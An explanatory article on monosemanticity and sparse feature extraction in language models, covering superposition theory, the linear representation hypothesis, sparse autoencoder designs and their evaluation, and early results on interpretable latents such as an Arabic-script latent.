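# Monosemanticity and sparse feature extraction in language models

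## What is a feature, and why look for directions?

Sparse feature extraction is a family of methods for breaking the internal state of a language model into parts that each mean one thing. A language model produces long lists of numbers at every step of its computation. Researchers learn a large dictionary of patterns from those lists, usually with a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder, and then describe each new list as a sum of a few patterns. A pattern is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept, such as text in French or a mention of a dog.

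Sparse feature extraction is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computation, not only its inputs and outputs. Much of the interest comes from safety. If developers could read "flattering the user" or "deceiving the user" in a model's internal state, they could monitor or reduce it. Whether models have that kind of internal structure is an open empirical question.

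### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that for layer ℓ, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field:

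h′ = h₍ℓ₋₁₎ + Attn(h₍ℓ₋₁₎)

h₍ℓ₎ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running vector h is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. (The equations leave out a normalisation step, which for a fixed input mostly amounts to rescaling.) Since the model builds this vector by addition, it is natural to try to break it down into a sum.

The MLP block computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ turns h into a longer list, σ acts on each entry separately, and W₂ returns the result to the width of the residual stream. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero.

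An activation vector is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer, either in the residual stream or in the neurons. A direction is a unit vector in the same space. The projection of the activation vector onto a direction measures how strongly that direction is present. It is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

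A neuron is also a direction, one that runs along a single axis. The axes of an MLP's hidden layer form a privileged basis because the activation function σ acts on each axis separately. The residual stream has no such basis. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the neighbouring weights, and have the same model with different coordinates. There is therefore little point in interpreting individual coordinates of the residual stream, and researchers have to find the meaningful directions some other way.

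### Features, and how to test for one

"Feature" is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that shaped much of the later work, Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions without committing to any. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" counts as much as "cat". It could be any property that humans understand, but this would exclude chemical structure that a protein-folding model may well detect and nobody has named yet. Or it could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with this last definition in mind, and admitted that it is slightly circular.

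Barez and colleagues require a feature to be a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and also has a causal effect on whether the concept shows up in behaviour. These definitions all treat a feature as belonging to the model. It is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model itself represents. A latent, by contrast, is one learned entry of a dictionary, with its own direction and its own strength on each token, and it may or may not match a feature.

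Researchers have a few standard ways of checking a candidate direction v.

- **Probe.** A probe is a simple classifier trained on activation vectors with labelled examples. To probe for French, one collects activations from French and non-French text and fits a direction whose dot product with h is high on the first group and low on the second. Success shows that the information is present. The model may still make no use of it.
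- **Steering.** The researcher adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, and watches how the output changes. A negative α should suppress the concept.
- **Ablation.** The researcher removes the direction's contribution, replacing h with h − (v·h)v, and looks at what stops working.

These support claims of different strength. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and practice, distinguish six levels of claim about a feature:

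1. The activations carry some information about it.
2. A stated kind of decoder can read its value to a stated accuracy.
3. A method has recovered its actual direction.
4. A reconstruction can stand in for the original activations without changing the model's behaviour.
5. Intervening on the feature moves behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. The account correctly predicts the results of experiments to which nobody fitted it.

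A good probe score is evidence for the weaker claims near the top of this list. Steering and ablation provide evidence about the fifth level. Evidence for one level does not automatically support the others.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

In some vision models, many neurons are easy to interpret. For instance, the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 contain neurons that detect curves. Neurons this easy to interpret seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

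Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation called the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with d. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the readout of every feature whose direction overlaps with it also responds slightly.

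Whether the interference is worth accepting depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely each feature is active. Most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King, and most aren't part of a clause about music. Features this rare are seldom active together, so they seldom interfere.

"Toy Models of Superposition" tests whether training produces such an arrangement, using networks small enough to inspect completely. The input is a synthetic list x of feature values, each of them zero with some fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into fewer dimensions as h = Wx, then computes a reconstruction, ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column i of W is the direction of feature i, so the features' directions are known. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on features the experimenters designated as important.

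With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network keeps depends on sparsity. When features are dense, it gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five, arranged in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the same network stores only as many features as it has dimensions, because in a linear network the interference from an extra feature raises the loss at least as much as representing that feature lowers it. The ReLU changes this tradeoff by removing negative interference, and a negative bias b can push small positive interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it too.

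A smaller experiment used two features and one dimension. The first feature's importance was fixed at 1, while the second's varied from 0.1 to 10, as did the sparsity of both features across its own range. As these settings changed, the second feature appeared to switch abruptly between being absent, being stored in superposition, and having the dimension to itself.

### The pentagon, worked through

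Suppose five features, A to E, lie on unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane. The readout for feature B is the dot product of the activation vector with B's direction. A and C are each 72 degrees from B, and cos 72° is 0.31, so when A alone is active at full strength, B's readout is 0.31 although B is absent. A bias of −0.31 brings this to zero. D and E are each 144 degrees from B and contribute −0.81 each, which the ReLU removes even without the bias.

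| Active features (strength 1) | B's raw readout | After bias of −0.31 and ReLU | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 1.00 | 0.69 | correct, but shrunk |
| A | 0.31 | 0 | correct |
| D | −0.81 | 0 | correct |
| A and C | 0.62 | 0.31 | false alarm |
| B and D | 0.19 | 0 | missed |

The shrinkage in the first row is easy to repair by scaling up the directions and the bias together. The false alarm is not. A and C at full strength add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along B. B alone at strength 0.62 would produce the same vector, so no decoder of any kind can tell the two inputs apart. (A and C, meanwhile, both read as zero.)

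The arrangement still works because A and C are seldom active together. If each feature is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, A and C are both active on 1% of inputs, a tenth as often as B. If each is active on 1% of inputs, A and C are both active on one input in 10,000, a hundredth as often as B.

Shi and colleagues solve an even smaller case exactly, in which two on/off features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU readout fails only when both features are on. If each is on with probability p, the ReLU readout recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 89% at p = 0.1 and 99% at p = 0.01. The best purely linear readout recovers 50%, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

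Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, analysed how large the benefit can be in a variant of the toy network with no bias and an odd power tᵐ in place of the ReLU. They measured how far the reconstruction error falls below that of always guessing zero. With d dimensions and features active with probability p, directions at right angles reduce the error by order pd. When features are very sparse and very numerous, superposition reduces it by order pdᵐ, so with a cubic activation the advantage grows as d². At higher densities their upper and lower bounds don't match, so the size of the benefit is unsettled.

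All of this concerns small networks and artificial data. Elhage and colleagues can see every direction in their toy networks, so they can say that superposition actually occurs there, but they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Superposition, as they define it, already assumes that each feature has a direction. The name for that assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. In symbols, an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum,

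h(x) ≈ α₁(x)φ₁ + α₂(x)φ₂ + …

where φᵢ is the direction of feature i and αᵢ(x) is how strongly the text x exhibits it. The αs can be as complicated as you like: whether a sentence is sarcastic is surely not a linear function of its words. Only the last step, from feature values to activation vector, has to be linear.

The strong form of the hypothesis applies this to all features, and the weak form applies it to many. The evidence for the weak form is good. An early example comes from word embeddings (vectors that represent single words), where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Barez and colleagues also cite the success of sparse autoencoders, steering along single directions, and linear probes across many models and concepts. They see substantial evidence against the strong form, including features that seem to lie on curves, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful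 approximation in some settings rather than a universal law.

The architecture of a network also gives some reason to expect at least a good deal of linearity. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step, whereas extracting a feature from a nonlinear code would take several layers. This makes linear codes easier to use, though a model could still sometimes use other kinds.

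### How many features fit?

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that people use the linear representation hypothesis to mean two things. *Linear representation* means that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. *Linear accessibility* means that each feature's value can be recovered, to within some error ε, by taking a dot product with the activation vector. Linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility. For example, a weighted sum of two features in one dimension is a single number, from which the two values generally can't be recovered.

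The two also involve different vectors. Suppose the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap. A probe for "cat" can still be perfect, as long as it is at right angles to the "happy" direction. How well a probe works depends on the angle between it and the other features' directions, even when the features' directions overlap heavily.

Suppose a layer must represent m features, of which at most k are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, classical results from compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) show that the required number of dimensions d is of order k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues prove that for linear decoding, order k² log m is enough, and that little improvement is possible because at least order (k²/log k) · log(m/k) is necessary.

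The upper bound holds because if every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active features together add less than ε of error to any readout. Random directions for m features overlap by less than μ once the number of dimensions d is around (log m)/μ², and setting μ = ε/k gives k²(log m)/ε². With the constants from the proof, a million features with ten active at a time and an error below one half fit in about 23,000 dimensions. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples that figure, while squaring the total number of features, from a million to a trillion, only about doubles it. So the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its width, and the tight constraint is how many can be active together.

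They also show that, for on/off features, adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear readout does not improve the scaling. This is compatible with the toy models' results because the criteria for success differ. The guarantee must hold for *every* combination of k features, including the A-and-C cases, while the toy networks are trained to minimise average error, which can be low despite rare failures.

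*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) quantifies that difference for a related task, recovering which of n on/off features are active from ReLU(WᵀWx + b). If every combination has to work, the number of active features can reach order √d for the best arrangements studied. If the active features are random and a small chance of failure is acceptable, it can reach order d/log n, which is much larger for wide layers. Much of the quadratic growth in required width seems to come from guaranteeing recovery even for unlucky combinations.

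These results show only that a layer could hold many more features than it has dimensions. Even if it did, the next layer could not use all of them individually, because it has just one readout per neuron.

### What polysemantic neurons and readable latents don't prove

Polysemantic neurons are an observation and superposition is one explanation of it, though people often treat the two as the same. Shi and colleagues show that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In their example, two features lie along the axes of two neurons, so each neuron has one meaning. Rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. But the features are still at right angles, there are no more of them than there are dimensions, and rotating back recovers both fully.

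The "right" concepts may also be ones the researcher did not think of. A network can multiply two numbers x and y by using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Its neurons would then respond to x + y and x − y, so someone testing them for x and y would call them polysemantic, even though the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own. Some researchers went further in 2026 and argued that neurons are more usable as units of analysis than the superposition account suggests.

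Interpretable latents don't settle whether a model has more features than dimensions, either. A dictionary with four times as many entries as dimensions may contain thousands of readable ones, but their number doesn't establish how many features the model had, because the researcher chose the dictionary's size before training it. Barez and colleagues note that dictionary learning can return interpretable features even without superposition. For example, a large dictionary could split one broad feature into a dozen narrow, readable latents. Superposition probably explains a good part of what researchers see in language models, but its presence in those models is still a hypothesis.

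### Three separate claims

The case for sparse feature extraction rests on three claims, and evidence for one of them often gets cited in support of another.

The linear representation hypothesis is that features are directions in a model's activation space. Researchers disagree about how far it extends. It fails where a model encodes something as a curve, or where the thing worth naming is a step of computation rather than a state.

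Even if every feature were a direction, a sparse autoencoder might not find the model's features. Its dictionary, the set of directions it learns, might rebuild activations accurately from readable parts and still divide them up differently from the model. Theory gives some reason for hope. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that activations are exactly a sparse sum of feature directions and that the data are rich enough to cover the combinations of features. Among dictionaries with the best trade-off between size and entries needed per input, any rival to the true one must then use at least twice as many entries on some input. This distinguishes the true dictionary under those assumptions, but training may not find it in a real model, which meets them only roughly.

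**The third claim is that high-level behaviours consist of features.** The first two claims could be true of French text and mentions of dogs but false of sycophancy, which might be spread over hundreds of latents or have no stable internal counterpart. A researcher can also use labelled examples of flattering and frank answers to fit a direction for sycophancy and steer with it, without training a dictionary. If the steering works, that is evidence that the behaviour has a usable direction, but not that a sparse autoencoder would have found it or that it is a single feature rather than a combination of several.

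## How does a sparse autoencoder find features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to copy a language model's activation vectors. It turns each vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from the few nonzero ones. Its training data contain no labels or list of concepts. If activations are sums of a few feature directions, learning those directions should be a good way to rebuild the activations from a few parts.

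In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Most later SAEs modify their design.

### The procedure

Researchers choose one place in the model, run the model over a large body of text, and save the activation vector from that place for every token. Bricken and colleagues saved 8 billion vectors of neuron activations. Raw vectors can be orders of magnitude longer at one layer than at another. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) therefore divided the vectors from each place by a constant that brings their mean squared length to 1, which makes it easier to use the same training settings throughout the model.

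Call one saved vector x, and let d be the number of entries in it. The researcher picks the number of latents, M, which is usually many times d. The encoder computes a strength for each latent:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

- b_d, the decoder bias, is a vector of d learned numbers. It serves as a baseline activation, which the encoder subtracts from x.
- W_e is a matrix with M rows and d columns. The dot product of row i with x − b_d is the raw evidence for latent i.
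- b_e, the encoder bias, holds one learned number per latent. If the number is negative, weak evidence won't activate the latent.
- ReLU is the nonlinearity. It turns negative results into zeros.
- f is the resulting list of M strengths. Latent i is active on this token if f_i is above zero.

The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The matrix W_d has d rows and M columns. Column i is a unit vector, v_i, which is the direction of latent i. Multiplying out gives x̂ = b_d + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …. This is the weighted sum from the linear representation hypothesis, with latents in place of features.

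The loss, which training tries to make small, has two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty. The sum of the strengths is the L1 norm of f, and the researcher chooses the positive number λ to set how much accuracy to give up for sparsity.

The L1 norm is a substitute for the number of active latents, which would be more natural to penalise. An optimiser works by calculating how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, and a tiny change in a strength almost never changes the count, whereas the L1 norm changes smoothly. The directions have to be unit vectors because otherwise training could halve every strength and double every direction, which would halve the penalty while leaving the reconstruction the same.

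An optimiser, usually Adam, adjusts W_e, W_d and both biases over many batches of saved vectors. The language model itself doesn't change.

Training gives each latent a direction but no label. To label one, a researcher can read the passages that activate it most and write down what they have in common. That is impractical for a million latents, so researchers often use a language model instead. McDougall and colleagues show the model text that does and doesn't activate the latent, ask it for an explanation, and score the explanation by how well the model can use it to sort further passages by whether they activate the latent.

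This encoder is a crude way to find the sparsest sum of the given directions that matches x. The problem is computationally hard (NP-hard in its exact form), and there are more sophisticated methods than one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues tried several but kept the SAE because it scales to billions of vectors and is only about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers. A stronger method might recover features that the model itself can't access. This precaution is reasonable, but an SAE's encoder may miss a feature that the model needs several layers to read.

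### What the sparsity penalty rewards

Take a dictionary of three latents in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1. Suppose that a token produces the activation vector (1.2, 1.6), and ignore the biases. Two different sums rebuild it exactly:

- 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6), at an L1 cost of 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8
- 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), at an L1 cost of 2.0

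The squared error is zero whether one latent is active or two, so only the penalty differs. For any positive λ, the penalty is 0.8λ lower with the single latent. The single latent also has the lower penalty if we count active latents instead of adding their strengths.

Two different models could have produced this vector. In the first, (1, 0) means "red", (0, 1) means "triangle", and later layers use the two separately. The token happens to be about a red triangle. The second model has a single feature along (0.6, 0.8). The SAE's loss depends only on the activation vector, which is identical in the two models, so training favors the single latent in both cases, even though it is correct only for the second model. Telling the cases apart requires evidence from outside the SAE's training, such as how the model behaves when somebody changes "red" alone.

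The length of a sum of vectors is never greater than the sum of their lengths, so one latent for a combination never has a higher L1 penalty than separate latents for its parts.

Dictionaries are kept from filling up with combinations because the number of latents is limited and a combined latent matches only one ratio of its parts exactly. If red and triangle are both present at strength 1, the vector is (1, 1), which the combined latent (0.6, 0.8) can't rebuild alone. Adding some of the red latent rebuilds it, since 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.25 × (1, 0) = (1, 1), and the L1 penalty is still lower than with separate red and triangle latents (1.5 against 2.0). How many combinations a dictionary learns in practice should depend on how often the parts occur together and how many spare latents it has.

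In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues use the red triangle to illustrate the same problem, which they call feature composition. They credit it partly to toy-model experiments by Anders and colleagues from 2024. McDougall and colleagues list as an open question whether feature composition also occurs in SAEs trained on real language models.

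The example also shows why the encoder can't reuse the decoder's directions. The dot products of (1.2, 1.6) with the three directions are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. If all three latents activated at those strengths, the reconstruction would be (2.4, 3.2), twice the input. So the encoder has to learn to switch off the latents for the parts. An encoder row of (1, −0.75) would do this for "red", since it gives 1 on the vector (1, 0) and 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 on the red triangle. The "red" latent then doesn't activate on some red things, a fault called feature absorption.

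### Measuring a reconstruction

Papers on SAEs usually report three numbers.

L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Lower means sparser.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Both sums run over many tokens, and x̄ is the mean activation vector. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 if every reconstruction is x̄. Some papers report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 minus this score.

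The third number is the rise in the language model's loss. This loss measures how poorly the model predicts the next token. The researcher measures it on some text, then measures it again on the same text with x̂ in place of x at the chosen layer, so that the later layers use the reconstruction. The difference is how much the reconstruction worsens the model's predictions.

The rise in loss is a useful check on explained variance because errors of the same size can harm the model's predictions by different amounts. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gives an example from GPT-2 small. In most of the model's layers, the residual-stream vector at the first token is more than ten times as long as at other tokens. SAEs reconstruct first-token vectors with a lower relative error than the rest, yet replacing them with their reconstructions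 raises the loss more.

None of the three numbers measures whether the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary with enough latents could have a separate one for practically every activation vector. It would have an L0 of 1 and near-perfect explained variance, but nobody would learn anything from it. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of quality and didn't find a satisfactory one. Two years later, McDougall and colleagues wrote that there was still no consensus.

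### Shrinkage, and better ways to choose the active latents

The L1 penalty pulls every active latent below its correct strength, an effect researchers call shrinkage. In the red triangle example, let the combined latent have strength c, with a correct value of 2. The loss is (2 − c)² + λc, which is smallest at c = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the loss is therefore smallest at a strength of 1.9.

To test for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues froze a trained SAE's decoder and its choice of active latents on each token, then recalculated the best strengths for those latents. In ReLU SAEs, the strengths increased on average, as expected if the penalty had been shrinking them.

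*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem with the ReLU, which also appeared in the pentagon example. A bias low enough to remove false alarms also shrinks every correct detection.

Most later designs change the rule that turns raw evidence into strengths. The table applies each rule to two invented tokens and four latents. In this example, three latents should be active on token 1 and one on token 2, and the small positive numbers are interference.

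| Rule | Strengths on token 1 | Strengths on token 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw evidence | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.3 | 2.5, 0.4, 0.2, −1.0 |
| ReLU | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.3 | 2.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0 |
| ReLU, bias lowered by 0.4 | 2.6, 1.6, 1.1, 0 | 2.1, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 2.0, 0, 0 | 2.5, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds of 1 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0 | 2.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0 | 2.5, 0, 0, 0 |

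**TopK.** Gao and colleagues keep the k largest values on each token and set the rest to zero. This rule guarantees sparsity, so the loss is just the squared error. Without a penalty, nothing causes shrinkage, and when they recalculated the strengths in TopK SAEs, they found no upward drift. Researchers can also set L0 directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. The weakness is that every token gets the same number of latents, regardless of how many features are present. In the table, this removes a correct latent from token 1 and adds a false alarm to token 2.

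JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also replaced the L1 penalty with λ times the number of active latents.

The penalty counts active latents, and a count doesn't respond to tiny changes in a threshold. The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, so it can be used to adjust the threshold. Raising the threshold slightly switches the latent off on the few tokens where the evidence was only just above it. Each time this happens, the penalty falls by λ and the squared error usually rises. One can estimate which effect is larger from the tokens where the evidence is close to the threshold, then move the threshold accordingly.

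On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK SAEs at the same L0. Both designs produced a few latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, and these tended to be hard to interpret. In a JumpReLU dictionary of 131,000 latents, fewer than 0.06% fired that often.

**BatchTopK**, described in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the n × k largest latent values across a training batch of n tokens. Each token still has k active latents on average, but individual tokens can have more or fewer. In one of the paper's SAEs, the count ranged from 1 to more than 80. The tokens with very few active latents were mostly the marker that opens each text, where the activation carries little information.

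A token's latents shouldn't depend on which other tokens are in its batch, so the autoencoder switches to a single fixed threshold after training. On GPT-2 small, this design beat both TopK and JumpReLU. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU at every sparsity tested, but it increased the model's loss less than JumpReLU did only at the sparsest setting, k = 16. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this design for all its SAEs.

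None of these rules solves the red triangle problem. With k = 1, TopK keeps only the combined latent, because its value of 2.0 is larger than 1.2 and 1.6.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The Matryoshka SAE, from a 2025 paper by Bussmann and colleagues, partly solves this problem. It is named after Russian nesting dolls. The researcher puts the latents in a fixed order and chooses several cut-off points, say the first 1,000, the first 10,000 and all 50,000. For each cut-off, the SAE must reconstruct the activation using only the latents before it, and the loss adds up the squared errors of all these reconstructions. Because the early latents must reconstruct the activation reasonably well on their own, they tend to become general, while later latents can be more specific.

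Suppose that "red" and "triangle" are the first two latents and the combination is the third, and that the loss includes the reconstruction error from the first two latents as well as from all three. If only the combined latent fires on (1.2, 1.6), the full reconstruction is exact, but the reconstruction from the first two latents is (0, 0), with a squared error of 1.2² + 1.6² = 4. If "red" and "triangle" fire instead, both errors are zero. The L1 penalty is 0.8λ higher for the separate latents, so they now have the lower total loss for any λ below 5. This result depends on the order of the latents, and if red triangles were much more common than other red things or other triangles, the combination might take one of the first two places.

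Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka SAE on synthetic data in which specific features appear only together with a general one. The general latent became inactive in a standard SAE whenever a specific one was active, but it stayed active in the Matryoshka version, whose learned directions closely matched the true ones. In their language-model experiments, however, the Matryoshka version's reconstructions were somewhat less accurate. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nested training also does not guarantee that separate training runs will arrive at the same useful latents.

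### Dead latents and dictionary size

Many latents stop activating during training. A latent that is never active contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training provides no information about how to improve it, and it tends to stay inactive. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their experiments died. They also cite a 2024 Anthropic dictionary, by Templeton and colleagues, in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

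Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of dead latents to match activation vectors that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. Gao and colleagues initialize each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction and add a small extra term to the loss. This term trains the dead latents with the highest raw values, typically 512 of them, to predict the error left by the live latents. The term gives dead latents a training signal again and adds about 10% to the computation.

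Researchers have no agreed way to choose the size of a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. A bigger dictionary rebuilds activations more accurately at the same L0, but some of the improvement comes from feature splitting, in which narrower latents replace a general one. A latent for punctuation might split into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. In 2025, Leask and colleagues found that when they doubled a dictionary's size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represented something new.

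Gao and colleagues report that larger dictionaries did better on nearly all their tests, including a test of whether any single latent can serve as a probe on 61 classification tasks. Bussmann and colleagues cite other evaluations in which larger standard SAEs did worse on practical tasks. Both results can hold because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that fits a given test, even as its general latents split into narrower ones. The right size probably depends on what the dictionary is for.

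Larger dictionaries also take more compute to train. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed grew roughly as the dictionary size M to the power 0.65. Doubling the dictionary therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens, and each token takes about twice as much compute to process, so the total compute roughly triples. Adding latents may not remove all the error. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to the unexplained variance includes a part that doesn't shrink as the dictionary grows. With 32 active latents per token, this part is about 20% of the variance. They suggest that it could be noise, or structure that is hard to write as a sparse sum.

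### Which layer, and where in it

An SAE is trained on activations from one place in the model, so the choice of place limits which features it can find. Bricken and colleagues used the neurons of an MLP block. Gao and colleagues used the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4, hoping to find a layer that had many features but wasn't yet specialised for predicting the next token. In GPT-2 small, latents from earlier layers were easier to explain as patterns of tokens, while latents from later layers did better on the classification tasks. Results from the last layer looked worse.

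McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on each layer's attention output, MLP output, and the residual stream after both. Explained variance was about the same at all three sites, but replacing the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction damaged the model's predictions most. This makes sense because a block's output is only one of the many additions that make up the residual stream.

The relative scale of the directions at a site also matters. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation vector by a matrix to get a score for each possible token, and this matrix stretches some directions much more than others. If it stretches one direction by a factor of 100 and leaves another unchanged, an error along the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error on the scores as an equal error along the second.

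Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied the effect of this stretching with synthetic data that had 16 known directions in eight dimensions. They measured how closely the directions SAEs learned lined up with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. When the data were sparse sums before the stretching, undoing it first raised the score from 0.50 to 0.84. When the data were sparse sums after the stretching, undoing it lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.48. Neither choice is better in general, and nobody knows beforehand in which coordinates a real language model's features, if there are any, form a sparse sum.

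### From GPT-4 to Gemma Scope 2

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. Only 7% of the latents were dead. When they replaced GPT-4's residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's loss rose to the level expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older scale, which sets the loss with the true activation at 100% and the loss with a vector of zeros at 0%. But replacing the residual stream with zeros ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. The 10% figure gives a better sense of how much was missing. More training might have recovered some of it, because Gao and colleagues had to stop training the SAE while it was still improving. They also judged that many of the latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, were not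 yet adequately monosemantic.

Outside researchers don't have access to GPT-4's internals, so much of their work depends on dictionaries for open models. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) covers Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents at each of the three sites, with target L0s of 10 and 100. Four depths in each model also have residual-stream dictionaries with about a million latents. These are a sixteenth the size of the dictionary for GPT-4, but anyone can download them.

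The SAEs combine several of the fixes described above. They use JumpReLU with Matryoshka training and a penalty that grows as L0 moves away from its target in either direction. This penalty lets researchers control sparsity directly, which the original JumpReLU did not. An extra penalty on latents that fire too often removed all those active on more than 10% of tokens. McDougall and colleagues also made a second version of each SAE for the chat-tuned model by training the original further on the model's replies to real user prompts. The release also includes two related types of dictionary, transcoders, which cover a block's computation, and crosscoders, which cover several layers at once.

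By then, Google DeepMind had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, according to its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited about new SAE designs than about using existing ones to trace computations through a model and debug strange behaviour.

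## Are the latents interpretable?

In autumn 2023, two groups independently reported that latents were easier to describe than neurons or other candidate directions. Later work supports this finding, but has also found latents whose descriptions seem convincing yet leave out much of when the latents fire or what they do.

### The Arabic-script latent

Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron in their one-layer transformer. One latent fires on Arabic script, which is used to write Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. This is easy to check because the script has its own ranges of character codes, so a short program can score how likely a string is to be Arabic script without using the latent.

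Specificity is how reliably the context is present when the latent fires. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. The share rises with activation strength, from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% above a strength of 5.

Sensitivity, or how reliably the latent fires when the context is present, was weaker. The latent missed several examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the", and a different Arabic-script latent fired on them instead. Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activation strength correlated with the program's output at 0.74, which reflects both kinds of error.

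The researchers tested for a causal effect by ablating the latent. In one example, the model got worse at predicting every Arabic-script token and better at predicting a full stop. They also held the latent at its highest observed strength while the model continued a list of numbers, and the generated text shifted to match the latent's label. The autoencoder isn't trained on the model's output, so these effects are independent evidence that the model uses the latent's direction.

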